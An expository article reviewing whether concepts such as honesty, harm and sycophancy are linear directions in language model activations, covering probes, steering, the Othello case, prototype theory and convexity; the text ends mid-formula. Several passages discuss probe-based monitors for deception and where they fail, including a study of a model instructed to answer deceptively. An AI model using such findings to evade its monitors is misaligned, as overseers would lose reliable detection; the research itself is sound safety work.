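# Are honesty, harm and sycophancy linear directions in language models? What research on human concepts predicts and what probing finds

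## What linear geometry means and how it is tested

The linear representation hypothesis is the claim that a neural network represents concepts as directions in the space of its internal activations. Much language model safety research assumes some version of it. If honesty or harm corresponds to a single direction, a developer can monitor for deception or dangerous requests by computing one number, and can strengthen or weaken the property by adding one vector to the activations. If the concept has some other shape, the same monitor may work on the examples its developers tried and fail on others. Psychologists and philosophers have long disagreed about whether a human concept is a vector, a convex region of a space, or something whose similarities no fixed distance measure can reproduce. Testing these ideas on honesty, harm and sycophancy (a model's tendency to tell users what they want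 to hear) requires some terms from geometry and machine learning.

### Activations, directions and probes

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer it computes a list of numbers for each token, called the token's activation. A small research model may use 512 numbers per token, while large models use thousands. Just as two numbers fix a point on a map, an activation fixes a point in a space with one dimension per number, so words like "direction", "between" and "distance" apply to activations.

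A direction is a line through that space along which a concept supposedly varies. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) traces the idea to 2013, when Tomas Mikolov's group found that the vector from "king" to "queen" in an early language model was roughly the same as the vector from "man" to "woman", as if gender had its own direction.

The simplest way to estimate a direction is the difference in means. A researcher collects activations for, say, 500 honest answers and 500 dishonest ones, averages each set, and subtracts one average from the other. The main alternative is a linear probe, a classifier that multiplies each number in the activation *h* by a weight, sums the results and adds a constant:

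score = *w* · *h* + *b*

With weights (2, −1) and a constant of −1, the activation (3, 1) scores 4 and the activation (1, 2) scores −1. A score above zero counts as "concept present". Fitting a probe means finding the weights and constant that best reproduce a set of labels, without changing the language model.

Accuracy depends on where the cut-off is set, so many papers instead report AUROC, the chance that the probe scores a randomly chosen positive example above a randomly chosen negative one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. A value near 0 means that the probe ranks the examples almost perfectly but in reverse.

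Steering tests the direction experimentally. The researcher adds a multiple of the vector *v* to the activation *h* while the model is running, giving *h* + α*v*, and checks whether the output changes as expected for that concept.

Researchers compare two directions using cosine similarity, which is 1 when they point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they are opposite. In thousands of dimensions, almost any two random directions are nearly at right angles, so a cosine near zero is no evidence of a special relationship. The angle also depends on the choice of coordinates. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models* (Park, Choe and Veitch, 2023) showed that stretching the final-layer space, with a compensating change to the vectors for output words, changes the angles between concepts but leaves every output probability unchanged.

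Researchers often use probe weights and differences in means interchangeably, since both are lists of numbers of the same length. Yao, Li and Liu (2026), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, argue that they are different mathematical objects. A difference in means is a displacement between two points, while probe weights are a rule for computing a score from a point. A well-fitted rule gives less weight to numbers that vary for unrelated reasons, so the weights can point in a very different direction from the displacement. Gao, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *RAPTOR*, compared methods on six models and six datasets. Their tuned linear probe beat the difference in means by about 4 percentage points at the best layer, but the difference in means changed less on average when they dropped a fifth of the examples and estimated the direction again.

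### Strong, weak and local versions of the hypothesis

Lee and colleagues counted two papers using the phrase "linear representation hypothesis" in 2022 and 447 in 2025. The phrase has referred to several different claims. In 2024 Lewis Smith distinguished a strong form, that all the features a network uses are directions, from a weak form, that some are.

The strong form of the linear hypothesis is false. Language models represent the days of the week in a circle, and some older recurrent networks store a token's position in concentric shells. A circle still lies in a flat plane, and Yao and colleagues accept that a feature may be linear without being one-dimensional. By that definition the circle counts as linear, but a monitor could not rely on a single vector to read it.

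By contrast, the weak form is almost impossible to refute, because its defender can answer any counterexample by saying that the feature was not one of the "some". Lee and colleagues therefore propose that a claim of linearity must name a model, a place in the model (usually a layer), a concept and a dataset. The claim holds if some weighted sum of the activations plus a constant predicts the concept with an average error on that dataset below a stated tolerance.

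The choice of test data, concept definition, layer and accuracy threshold can each change whether a concept appears to be linear. GloVe word vectors solved 75% of the analogies in one test and under 30% in a larger one. One paper on "gender" may examine pairs like "king" and "queen", while another examines stereotypes about nurses. The mathematical arguments that training should produce linear structure mostly concern the last layer, but experiments tend to find the clearest structure in the middle layers. A probe with 75% accuracy can count for or against the hypothesis depending on the threshold, which few papers set in advance.

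Lee and colleagues also separate two claims that researchers often conflate. A concept is decodable if a probe can recover it from the activations. The model uses the concept if its later computation depends on it, so that changing the representation changes the output accordingly. Park and colleagues had already distinguished a concept that a probe can measure from one that a steering vector can change, and proved that the two correspond under certain conditions. Their proof covers only the final layer, so in other layers researchers have to establish each claim separately.

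### Half-spaces, discs and either-or patterns

A linear probe divides activation space with a flat boundary, which is a line in two dimensions, a plane in three, and the equivalent in thousands. The probe assigns everything on one side, called a half-space, to the concept.

A region is convex if it contains every point lying between any two of its members. Every half-space is convex, but many convex regions are not half-spaces. Three patterns on a sheet of paper, with the origin at its centre, make the difference visible:

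- **A half-space.** The concept covers everything to the right of a vertical line. Both the concept and its absence are convex, and a single score, the distance to the right, tells them apart.
- **A disc.** The concept covers a circle around the origin. The disc is convex, but its surroundings are not, since the origin lies between a point far to the left and a point far to the right. No straight line has the disc on one side and all of its surroundings on the other.
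- **An either-or pattern.** The concept holds at the corners (1, 1) and (−1, −1) and fails at (1, −1) and (−1, 1). The point halfway between the two positive corners is the origin, and so is the point halfway between the two negative ones. A separating line would have to put the origin on both sides of itself.

If a flat boundary separates a concept perfectly, both the concept and its complement are convex, which is a stricter condition than convexity of the concept alone. Whether such a boundary exists also depends on which quantities are available. *Understanding the Nature of Generative AI as Threshold Logic in High-Dimensional Space* (2026) points out that one extra dimension is enough to solve the either-or problem. If a network multiplies the two coordinates and stores the product as a third, the positive corners get 1, the negative corners get −1, and a flat plane divides them. Storing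 the distance from the origin makes the disc separable in the same way. A linear probe can therefore fail on a concept at one layer and succeed at the next.

A distance must obey three rules, called the metric axioms. Minimality requires that a thing lie at distance zero from itself and farther from anything else. Symmetry requires that A be as far from B as B is from A. The triangle inequality requires that the distance from A to C be no longer than the distance from A to B plus the distance from B to C. People's similarity judgements appear to break some of these rules, which is the basis for arguing that similarity is not a distance. But a linear probe uses no distances, so a model's honesty could be linearly decodable even if human similarity violated every axiom. Stretching the space tenfold along one axis, for example, changes the distance between any two points that differ along that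 axis, but each half-space remains a half-space and a suitably rescaled probe gives the same answers.

### The Othello case

A well-known example of how linearity depends on the choice of concept comes from Othello, a game in which two players place black and white discs on an eight-by-eight board and flip the opposing discs they enclose. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small language model, OthelloGPT, to predict legal moves from lists of earlier moves alone. Probes made of small neural networks could tell from the model's activations whether a square was black, white or empty. Linear probes did poorly, so Li and colleagues concluded that the model represented the board non-linearly.

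In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) used the same model but asked instead whether a disc belonged to the player about to move ("mine") or to the opponent ("yours").

| Method, three-way choice including "empty" | Accuracy at the earliest point probed | Best accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe on an untrained network | 37% | 37% |
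| Most common colour for that square and turn | 61.8% | 61.8% |
| Linear probe, black or white | 62.2% | 75.0% |
| Non-linear probe, black or white | 63.4% | 98.7% |
| Linear probe, mine or yours | 90.9% | 99.6% |

A rule that uses no information about the game in progress gets 61.8% (second row), so the linear probes for colour, at 62 to 75% (third row), added little. The probes for ownership passed 99% in the later layers.

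The either-or pattern explains the gap. Black moves on odd turns, so a black disc is "mine" on odd turns and "yours" on even ones. If the network stores ownership along one direction and whether the turn is odd or even along another, the four combinations sit at the corners of a square, with black on one diagonal and white on the other. A linear probe for colour would then succeed only if the network also computed the combination, which is of little use for predicting legal moves. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023), which arrived at the same relabelling, notes that the rules for a legal move depend only on whose disc is whose.

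Nanda and colleagues also tested whether the model used these directions. In 1,000 positions, they changed the apparent owner of a square by adding the matching vector at each layer, then compared the model's top moves with the legal moves on the altered board. The two sets differed by 2.72 moves on average without the added vector and by 0.10 with it. An elaborate editing method based on the non-linear probes did slightly worse, at 0.12.

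Black and white had seemed the obvious categories to everyone who looked at the board, and Nanda and colleagues take the episode as a warning about "projecting our preconceptions." The same warning applies to safety concepts. If a linear probe for "dishonest" fails, the model may have no such direction, or it may represent something related that the researcher has no label for. But a researcher who is free to redefine the concept until a probe succeeds can always find support for the weak hypothesis, so it is better to fix the concept before the test. The Othello result is not open to this objection, mainly because of the steering experiment.

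### Why separating examples proves little

In *d* dimensions, a flat boundary can split up to *d* + 1 points into any two groups, provided the points are in general position, meaning that no three lie on a line, no four on a plane, and so on. This is because a probe in *d* dimensions has *d* weights and one constant, so it has *d* + 1 adjustable numbers. Requiring it to output exactly 1 or −1 for each of *n* points gives *n* equations, which always have a solution if *n* is at most *d* + 1. A flat boundary can therefore split more points arbitrarily in higher dimensions.

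In two dimensions (*d* = 2), a straight line can separate any two-way labelling of three points, unless the points all lie on one line. Four points have 16 possible labellings, and a line can separate 14 of them. If the points are the corners of a square, the two exceptions are the labellings in which diagonally opposite corners match and neighbouring corners differ. For activations of 4,096 numbers, the three-point guarantee extends to 4,097 examples, so a researcher could label a thousand sentences by coin toss and still find a direction that perfectly separates heads from tails. Above 4,097 examples, the share of labellings that can be separated falls gradually. Thomas Cover's 1965 counting theorem implies that it is still half at 8,194 examples, twice as many.

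The theorem is only a guide to practice because real activations are less scattered than random points, but Gao and colleagues found the same thing in measured data. They could separate the training examples without error in 152 of 168 combinations of dataset and layer. In HateXplain, a dataset of posts labelled for hate speech, the training examples were perfectly separable in 26 of 28 layers, yet on new posts the tuned probe reached only 74 to 79% at the best layer across six models. Perfect separation of the training data is therefore almost no evidence of a linear direction, and a probe has to be judged mainly on how it performs on other data.

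A probe must at least work on examples it has not seen, and a random split can make this too easy if the test set contains near-copies of training examples. Gao and colleagues split a dataset of factual statements so that all statements about the same subject fell on the same side. Their probe's accuracy stayed at about 85%, but its lead over a more complicated alternative fell from 1.94 points to 0.01. Training on one topic, such as cities, and testing on another, such as chemical elements, is a harder test than using new subjects of a familiar kind, because the probe can no longer rely on the topic's vocabulary.

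Random labels can be used to check whether a probe is memorising words. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) gives each word a random label that stays the same wherever the word appears, so a probe can do well only by learning each word's label. The paper defines a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on this control, and finds that linear probes are more selective than small neural networks of similar accuracy. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (Pimentel and colleagues, 2020) criticises the control because a lookup table with no learned parameters solves it for every word already seen. The objection is fair in that the task bears little resemblance to language, but it matters less for a safety probe, where the worry is that "honest" and "dishonest" examples contain different words.

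Another control replaces the trained model with an untrained one. Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) fed 300 film-review sentences to a language model with random weights and still got a probe that predicted sentiment better than chance. Their paper, *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, is named after a brain-scanning study that found apparent social emotion in a dead fish. The probe can work because "awful" and "wonderful" remain distinguishable after passing through random weights. The relevant measure is therefore the trained model's margin over the untrained network, which was more than 60 points in the Othello case.

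Comparing a trained probe with random directions is a weaker check. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026), a trained probe separated test prompts from ordinary conversations with an AUROC of 0.7 or more, while random directions stayed near 0.5 at every layer of six models. This rules out a test set so uneven that any direction would separate the two groups. But the random directions weren't fitted to any data, so the comparison can't show whether the trained probe learned a difference other than the intended one.

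### From decodable to used

None of these controls shows that the model uses the information the probe detects. To test that, researchers have to intervene on the model. In *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026) did this in a case where the right answer is known. They trained tiny models to close nested brackets, a task that seems to require counting how many brackets are open. A linear probe could estimate that count with a correlation of 0.67 in the harder versions of the task, but deleting the probe's direction from the activations did not reduce the models' accuracy. Blocking the link from a closing bracket back to its partner cut accuracy on distant pairs by 97 percentage points, while blocking a random link cut it by 1.4. Further experiments suggested that related information does help to set up the link, so the results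 show only that the models did not need the count in the place where the probe found it.

The gap also appears in a larger model with a concept closer to safety. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) studied a probe for true and false statements in Gemma-2-9B, a Google model with about nine billion parameters, when the model was instructed to answer deceptively. They used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks activations into thousands of simpler components, and ranked the components by the weight the probe gave them and by their influence on the model's answer. The top of the two rankings overlapped by only about 12%. Removing components that ranked high on both lists flipped the answer for 13 to 27% of statements. Removing the same number that only the probe weighted heavily flipped 6%, and removing the same number at random flipped 1%. The contrast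 was smaller when they repeated the experiment on five resamples of the data (10.5% against 5.9%), so the components that only the probe weighted heavily did have some effect, but the probe's weights were still a poor guide to what drove the answer.

Intervention results can also be misleading, as Méloux and colleagues point out. Networks often contain redundant pathways, so deleting a direction the model uses may change nothing because another pathway takes over. Pushing activations along a direction can also trigger a pathway that ordinary inputs leave inactive, in which case steering works even though the model does not normally rely on that direction. The evidence is strongest when removing and adding the direction both change the behaviour as predicted, on examples not used to find the direction, and leave unrelated behaviour unchanged.

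## The case for expecting a single direction

The most precise argument for directions starts from the way a language model picks its next word. At the last layer, a single activation *h* stands for the text so far. The model also has a vector *u* for every word in its vocabulary. It scores each word by the inner product of the two vectors (multiply the matching numbers and add up the results), and a word's probability grows exponentially with its score:

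P(word | text) ∝ exp(*h* · *u*(word))

The log-odds of "queen" over "king" therefore depend only on the difference between the two word vectors:

log [P(queen) / P(king)] = *h* · (*u*(queen) − *u*(king))

Suppose that after every text, the odds of "queen" over "king" equal the odds of "woman" over "man". Then the vector (*u*(queen) − *u*(king)) − (*u*(woman) − *u*(man)) has an inner product of zero with every activation. If the activations span the whole space, only the zero vector meets that condition, so the two differences are equal. By the same argument, a concept that shifts the odds by the same amount in many word pairs must be the same displacement in all of them.

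In a made-up two-dimensional space, let "king" be (3, 0), "queen" (3, 2), "man" (1, 0) and "woman" (1, 2). Subtracting the male word from the female word gives (0, 2) for both pairs. A text with the activation (1, 0.5) gives log-odds of 1 for both pairs, which makes the female word about 2.7 times as likely as the male one. A text with the activation (1, −1) gives log-odds of −2, which makes the female word about a seventh as likely. Only the second number in the activation affects these odds, so a probe can read gender from that number alone.

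### Counterfactual pairs and the causal inner product

Park and colleagues built a formal account of yes-or-no concepts on this scoring rule. They treat a concept as something a writer could change while leaving everything else the same, and specify it with counterfactual pairs, words that differ only in that concept. The concept has a direction if the vector differences within all its pairs point the same way, even if their lengths vary. For categories with many members, such as "mammal", later work from the same group uses polytopes, which are flat-sided solids.

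If such a direction exists, it is also a linear probe. Its inner product with *h* gives the log-odds within each pair, up to a positive factor that depends on the pair. Park and colleagues regard it as an ideal probe, because an ordinary one can pick up chance correlations in its training data. If the French texts in a dataset were mostly about men, a probe for French could partly detect text about men, whereas a direction built from word pairs would not.

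Steering needs a direction for texts as well as for words. In principle, this direction comes from pairs of texts such as "He is the monarch of England" and "She is the monarch of England". Adding it to *h* raises the odds of the female word without changing any concept that is causally separable from gender, meaning that the two can vary freely. Language is one such concept, since "king", "queen", "roi" and "reine" cover all four combinations of language and gender.

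Text pairs that differ in exactly one respect are hard to write, so Park and colleagues looked for a way to calculate the text direction from the word direction. The ordinary inner product does not provide one, because training leaves the angles between concepts arbitrary. They replaced it with a causal inner product, defined as one that puts causally separable concepts at right angles. Their estimate of it is

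⟨*p*, *q*⟩ = *p*ᵀ Cov(*u*)⁻¹ *q*

where Cov(*u*) is the covariance matrix of the word vectors, a table of how much their numbers vary, separately and together. Its inverse gives less weight to axes along which the vocabulary varies a lot. The estimate rests on the assumption that learning that a randomly chosen vocabulary word is French tells you almost nothing about whether it refers to a man. Under a causal inner product the word direction and the text direction coincide, so word pairs are enough to build a steering vector. The right-angle requirement still leaves one free scaling factor per dimension, and Park and colleagues had no principle for choosing these factors, so they set them all to 1.

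They tested the account on 27 concepts in LLaMA-2, a Meta model with seven billion parameters. The concepts included verb forms, capitalisation and translation between languages. They estimated each direction with one word pair left out, then checked whether that pair lined up with the direction better than random word pairs did. It did for every concept except the relation between a thing and one of its parts, perhaps because a thing has many parts, while a king has one female counterpart. They could also steer the model with the gender direction. As they added more of it to the activation for "Long live the", "queen" became the most likely next word and "king" dropped out of the top five.

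Unrelated concepts also came out nearly at right angles, but in a space this large random directions do too.

### Why training might make the displacements parallel

Park and colleagues proved what follows if a concept has a direction. In *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models*, Jiang, Rajendran and colleagues (2024) tried to show why a concept would have one. They model language as a set of yes-or-no concepts. A text fixes some concepts and leaves others open. For example, "The ruler of a kingdom is a" fixes royalty but not gender. The next word settles all the concepts.

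Jiang and colleagues' first proof resembles the argument about "queen" and "woman". If the odds of a concept don't depend on the other concepts, the differences for that concept are parallel, at least in the part of the space for texts that leave the concept open. This condition holds when concepts are statistically independent. When they are not, Jiang and colleagues prove only that the differences lie in a low-dimensional subspace.

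Real concepts are often not independent. In a text about chess, the odds of "queen" over "king" don't depend on gender. In stories, honest characters also tend to be kind and loyal. So for a concept like honesty, this first proof supports predicting a few dimensions better than it supports predicting one.

The second proof drops the independence condition and relies on gradient descent, the procedure that trains a model by adjusting its numbers in small steps. After a text that establishes that the monarch is a woman, "king" should have a probability close to zero. The exponential of a score gets close to zero only when the score is very negative, so training keeps pushing the inner products further apart. Earlier mathematical work showed that gradient descent on a problem of this form converges to the direction that separates the two cases by the widest margin. That direction is the same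 for every word pair, so the cosine similarity between the differences of any two pairs approaches 1.

This proof covers a simplified part of training in which the model learns only one concept at a time. Jiang and colleagues therefore ran simulations with three to seven concepts and randomly chosen dependencies between them. The average cosine between displacements for the same concept was at least 0.97, which suggests that the concepts do not have to be independent. In LLaMA-2, they compared directions for texts in different languages with directions for words. Matching concepts aligned better than mismatched ones, but less closely than in the simulations. They suggest the alignment may be weaker partly because abstract concepts do not necessarily lie in a one-dimensional space.

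### Analogies on a broader test

Displacements are not exactly constant. If they were, adding "woman" minus "man" to "king" would give "queen", and the same arithmetic would work for any other relation. But GloVe's accuracy dropped from 75% to under 30% on the larger test that Gladkova, Drozd and Matsuoka (2016) introduced in *Analogy-based Detection of Morphological and Semantic Relations With Word Embeddings*. The arithmetic also works best when the answer is already close to the starting word, as "queen" is to "king", so some of the early success may have had little to do with the displacement.

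Yet 22 of the 27 concepts that Park and colleagues tested came from that same larger collection, and all but one of them had a direction. The two tests used different models and different standards. An analogy counts as solved only if the calculated point is closer to the right word than to any other candidate in the vocabulary. Park and colleagues required only that the differences line up better than those between random words. The fall in accuracy is good evidence against an exactly constant displacement, but much weaker evidence against a shared direction with a lot of variation around it. That variation is still a problem for a safety monitor because it can put individual examples on the wrong side of the boundary.

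### Linear relations and word frequency

A second argument for directions comes from training data. Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*, asked why some factual relations are linear in a model and others are not. They studied 24 relations, such as the one between a country and its capital. For each relation they looked for a matrix *W* and a vector *b* that turn the activation for the subject ("France") at a middle layer into the last-layer activation that produces the object ("Paris"):

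object ≈ *W* · subject + *b*

They estimated *W* and *b* from eight examples by averaging how the model's output responds to small changes in the subject's activation. They then used these estimates to edit the model. If the rule for musicians and their instruments is right, they should be able to use it to change the activation for Miles Davis so that the model answers "guitar" instead of "trumpet". Their main measure of linearity was the share of edits that succeeded.

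They compared this measure with how often each subject and object appeared together in the training text. For the OLMo models, whose training data is public, they searched about two trillion tokens. Successful edits correlated more strongly with co-occurrence (0.82) than with the frequency of the subject alone (0.66) or the object alone (0.59). Edits succeeded more than 90% of the time, on average, once the pairs in a relation had appeared together about 1,000 times in the larger OLMo model, 2,000 times in an older model called GPT-J, and 4,000 times in the smaller OLMo model. Merullo and colleagues examined the OLMo models at eight points in training and found that how early the pairs reached the threshold made no difference.

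Accurate relations are usually linear, but stars and their constellations were an exception. These pairs appeared together only about 21 times on average. The larger OLMo model still named the right constellation 84% of the time when given a few examples, but only 44% of the edits worked. A model can therefore give accurate answers about a relation without storing it in a form that one linear rule captures.

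The frequency result is only weak evidence that models represent honesty, harm and flattery linearly, even though all three are common subjects in ordinary text. Merullo and colleagues counted specific pairs of names, and a lie has no fixed partner in the way that France has Paris. They left non-factual relations for future work. Their rule also uses a whole matrix, which can rotate and stretch the space in many directions, so its success does not imply that a single vector would be enough. And they did not alter the training data, so the effect may come from something else that common relations share, rather than from frequency itself.

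### What cognitive scientists mean by a vector

The third argument comes from research on human concepts. In *Why concepts are (probably) vectors*, Piantadosi, Muller and colleagues (2024) reviewed decades of competing theories and argued that vectors can accommodate the evidence for all of them.

The oldest case is similarity, which the psychologist Roger Shepard modelled from the 1960s on by placing items in a space so that the distances between them matched people's judgements. He recovered the colour wheel from ratings of how alike pairs of colours look. Distances can also explain typicality. People confirm that a robin is a bird faster than that a goose is, as they would if "robin" lay closer to "bird". Even concepts invented on the spot, such as "things to give someone who has just published a book", can be placed in a space, because a language model can represent a whole phrase as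 a vector, just as it can a word.

Relations are harder to represent, because "the lightning caused the fire" involves the same concepts as "the fire caused the lightning". One solution is to bind concepts by multiplication. Each name gets a vector, a long random list of 1s and −1s. We can record where two US presidents were born by multiplying "Virginia" by "Washington" number by number, multiplying "Texas" by "Johnson", and adding the two results. Dividing the sum by "Johnson" gives back "Texas" plus some noise, so one vector stores both facts.

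The example also shows why "concepts are vectors" is a weaker claim than "each concept is one direction". The combined vector contains the information that Washington was born in Virginia, but its inner product with the vector for "Virginia" is close to zero, so a probe along Virginia's own direction would not detect it. Piantadosi and colleagues describe a concept as a point in a space of thousands or millions of dimensions, which the mind projects into different tasks, "perhaps nonlinearly". On this view, honest statements need not all lie on one side of a flat boundary.

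The theory's breadth also weakens its predictions. Vectors with suitable operations can encode trees, logic and programming languages, so almost any finding about human concepts is compatible with the theory. Piantadosi and colleagues acknowledge that no current model covers the full range of human conceptual ability, and that the random vectors used for binding do not naturally reproduce the similarities Shepard measured.

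Zhang and McCoy (2026) make a more specific proposal along these lines in *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations*. They note that a sum of concept vectors cannot record order, since 2 + 1 + 7 equals 2 + 7 + 1. They propose combining each item with its role by multiplying every number in the item's vector by every number in the role's vector. If "chef" is (1, 2), the subject role is (1, 0) and the object role is (0, 1), then "chef" as subject becomes (1, 0, 2, 0) and "chef" as object becomes (0, 1, 0, 2), and these two vectors are at right angles.

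Zhang and McCoy tested this on sentences of the form "the actor will see the chef". A linear transformation of these combinations accounted for over 90% of the variation in three models that produce sentence vectors, and over 60% in three language models. On their account, linear probes work because a weighted sum is enough to recover the item in a given role, but each concept has a separate direction for each role. If honesty works the same way, "the user is lying" and "the assistant is lying" could require different probes.

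### Directions for 1,036 concepts

Most studies of directions examine a handful of concepts. *From Stories to Features* (Scherbakov, Chernikov and colleagues, October 2026) extracted vectors for 1,036 concepts related to AI safety. Each concept had an opposite, such as lying for truthfulness, and a short description of the contrast. Two language models wrote pairs of stories that shared a setting and characters but expressed opposite sides. The stories covered five languages and ten genres, with 1,000 per side for each concept and about two million in total, and cost roughly $500 to produce. The vector for a concept was the difference in means between its two sets of stories. The researchers repeated the extraction in six models with eight or nine billion parameters.

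Evidence for the linear hypothesis has to come from what the vectors can do, not from how many there are, because a difference in means exists for any two sets of examples. With 128 stories per side, the vectors separated new stories with a median AUROC of 0.985 to 0.997, depending on the model. They did almost as well or better on languages, genres and story-writing models left out of the extraction.

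Those scores are less impressive than they look, because a classifier that used only the words and two-word phrases in the English stories did about as well. Scherbakov and colleagues, who built it, report a median AUROC of 0.986. To see whether the vectors depended on vocabulary, they replaced the 60 most distinctive words for each of ten concepts with neutral nouns and extracted the vectors again. Eight of the ten new vectors had a cosine of at least 0.94 with the originals. This rules out dependence on a few distinctive words, but the stories still contained many others that could identify the concept.

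Truthfulness and lying were among the hardest pairs to tell apart from words alone, with an AUROC of 0.834. In every model family, the vector for this pair was also among the slowest 5% to stabilise as the number of stories grew. In general, vectors needed more stories to stabilise when the two sides used similar words. So the method is least efficient for the kind of concept a lie detector needs, one that depends on how a statement relates to what the speaker believes.

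The researchers then searched real conversations and web pages for the passages that scored highest on each vector, and asked a second language model whether the highlighted words expressed the concept. Every concept had at least one confirmed example in each model family. But the second model confirmed only about half of the top-ranked passages, and the search could not show how many relevant passages the vectors had missed. These results show that the vectors respond to their concepts outside the synthetic stories, but they don't measure how accurate a monitor would be.

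Steering gives better evidence that the vectors affect behaviour. A language model rated the steered answers from 0 to 2 for how well they expressed the concept, stayed on topic and read fluently. At the best settings, the average combined score was between 1.18 and 1.27. The side effects varied widely by model. At the highest strength, pushing towards the opposite side of a concept made 47% of answers from Alibaba's Qwen3-8B highly repetitive, compared with 2% from Gemma-2-9B.

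A further trial with prompts in seven languages mostly failed. At the two higher strengths, the only concept the judge detected was "uses first-person", because the model had collapsed into repeating "I". The vectors in this trial were 10 to 16 times as large as in the main experiment at the same nominal strength, so the failure probably had more to do with oversized vectors than with language.

The 1,036 vectors also overlap heavily. In Qwen3-8B, six underlying directions account for 64% of their combined variation. The largest runs roughly from good to bad and lines up closely with concepts such as earning or breaking trust. Even close neighbours such as warmth and empathy, with a cosine of 0.94, still differed by more than the estimation error. But Scherbakov and colleagues warn that a high score on one vector can come from a related concept. A monitor for dishonesty might respond partly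 to general unpleasantness.

### From the last layer to the middle layers

The proofs of Park, Jiang and their colleagues cover only the last layer, but the steering experiments worked best around the middle of each model, so the proofs do not explain these results. Lee and colleagues cite a study of a 28-layer model in which probing and steering for truthfulness, sycophancy, refusal and three other properties worked best at layer 15. Several known non-linear representations, including a spiral for numbers, come from the last layer, where the theory should be strongest.

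The proofs also concern a different kind of concept, one that can be read off a single word, as gender can be from "queen". Honesty has no counterfactual word pairs, because the same word, such as "yes", can be an honest answer to one question and a lie in response to another.

Scherbakov and colleagues offer a partial explanation for why the middle layers matter. A model's activation is a running total to which each layer adds. In the first half of each model they studied, the small neural network in each layer that processes every token separately mostly subtracts from the concept's eventual direction. Around the halfway point, these networks start adding to it. In all three model families, the layer where steering expressed the concept most strongly was within one layer of this change, probably because later layers then amplify the added vector.

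They also found that a token's score at these layers depends more on the words before it than on the token itself. Middle layers may therefore be a good place to find honesty or harm because they summarise the passage so far, while the last layer specialises in predicting the next word. That would explain where the directions appear, but not why a summary should store each concept along a straight line. One suggestion is that later layers can extract concepts stored this way with little computation, since those layers begin by taking weighted sums of the activation. Lee and colleagues consider this idea largely speculative and list the question as an open problem.

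## The case for expecting a convex region

A second tradition treats a concept as a region of a space and does not require anything to vary along a straight line. Its most developed form is the theory of conceptual spaces, which the philosopher Peter Gärdenfors first proposed in 1990. The theory predicts that the region is convex, so any colour between two shades of red is also red. If honesty or harm were such a region inside a language model, a single direction might capture only part of it.

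### Dimensions, domains and regions

*The Geometry and Dynamics of Meaning* (Gärdenfors, 2024) starts from quality dimensions, which are respects in which things can differ, such as height, temperature and pitch. Some dimensions are inseparable. A patch of colour with a hue must also have a saturation and a brightness. Gärdenfors calls a set of inseparable dimensions a domain if it is separable from all other dimensions. Colour is a domain with three dimensions, and temperature is a domain with one. An object is a point in the space these dimensions form, and the closer two points are, the more similar the objects.

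A property such as "red" is a region of a single domain, and the theory's central claim is that natural properties are convex regions. Gärdenfors predicts that no language has a basic adjective meaning "green or orange", because those colours occupy separate patches of colour space. He also predicts that no language has one meaning "long and hot", because it would draw on two domains.

Most nouns combine several domains. "Apple" covers a region in each of several domains, such as size, shape and taste, and its meaning includes how much each domain matters. "Roe" and "caviar" both refer to fish eggs, but "roe" gives more weight to biology and "caviar" to food.

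Gärdenfors wants to explain how children learn words so quickly. From early childhood to their teens, they learn nine or ten words a day on average, often from very few examples. Convex concepts would make this easier, because a child who has heard two shades called "red" could infer that every shade between them is red too.

### How prototypes produce convex cells

The main theoretical argument for convexity comes from prototype theory, which the psychologist Eleanor Rosch developed in the 1970s to account for typicality, such as the robin's advantage over the goose as an example of a bird. Suppose that each category has a prototype, which is the average of the examples a person has met, and that people assign each new thing to the category with the nearest prototype. If distance is ordinary straight-line (Euclidean) distance, a point *x* is closer to prototype *p* than to prototype *q*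 when

‖*x* − *p*‖² < ‖*x* − *q*‖²

Multiplying out both sides produces the term ‖*x*‖² on each. These terms cancel, leaving

2(*p* − *q*) · *x* > ‖*p*‖² − ‖*q*‖²

This is a linear probe whose weights are twice the difference between the prototypes and whose boundary is the flat surface halfway between them. With only two categories, prototype theory therefore predicts a half-space whose defining direction is the difference in means.

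With three or more categories, a point belongs to *p* only if it passes this test against every other category. The cell around *p* is therefore the overlap of several half-spaces. An overlap of convex regions is convex, because a line segment between any two points in the overlap stays inside every region. Together, the cells form a partition called a Voronoi tessellation.

Suppose the typical cup is 8 cm wide and 8 cm tall, the typical bowl is 24 cm wide and 8 cm tall, and the typical vase is 8 cm wide and 24 cm tall. Under the nearest-prototype rule, anything less than 16 cm in both width and height is a cup. This region is convex. The region outside it is not convex, because it contains a bowl 20 cm wide and 4 cm tall and a vase 4 cm wide and 20 cm tall, but the vessel halfway between them is 12 cm by 12 cm, which makes it a cup. Therefore, no weighted sum of width and height can separate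 cups from everything else.

### The colour evidence and the dispute over convexity

The best evidence for convexity comes from colour words. Kay and Cook's *World Color Survey* describes colour names collected from speakers of 110 unwritten languages, with an average of 24 speakers per language. The linguist Gerhard Jäger reduced the speakers' answers to their main statistical patterns and found that the colour categories were convex, with negligible exceptions. Gärdenfors counts this finding as strong support for convexity.

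Colour, however, is an unusually favourable case, because it is a single perceptual domain in which psychologists have measured the distances between colours in detail. In *A case against convexity in conceptual spaces*, Hernández-Conde argues that the same result is not guaranteed in domains that have little to do with perception. He also disputes the derivation of convexity from prototypes at three points.

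Prototype theory implies that if a bird belongs to a category, anything on the straight line between that bird and the category's prototype should belong too. A region with this property is star-shaped, but it need not be convex, as a five-pointed star shows. Star-shaped regions also explain why some members seem more typical than others, since typicality still depends on distance from the prototype.

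The second is the choice of distance. Psychologists often use a general formula with an adjustable exponent *p*:

d(*A*, *B*) = (Σ |*A*ᵢ − *B*ᵢ|ᵖ)^(1/*p*)

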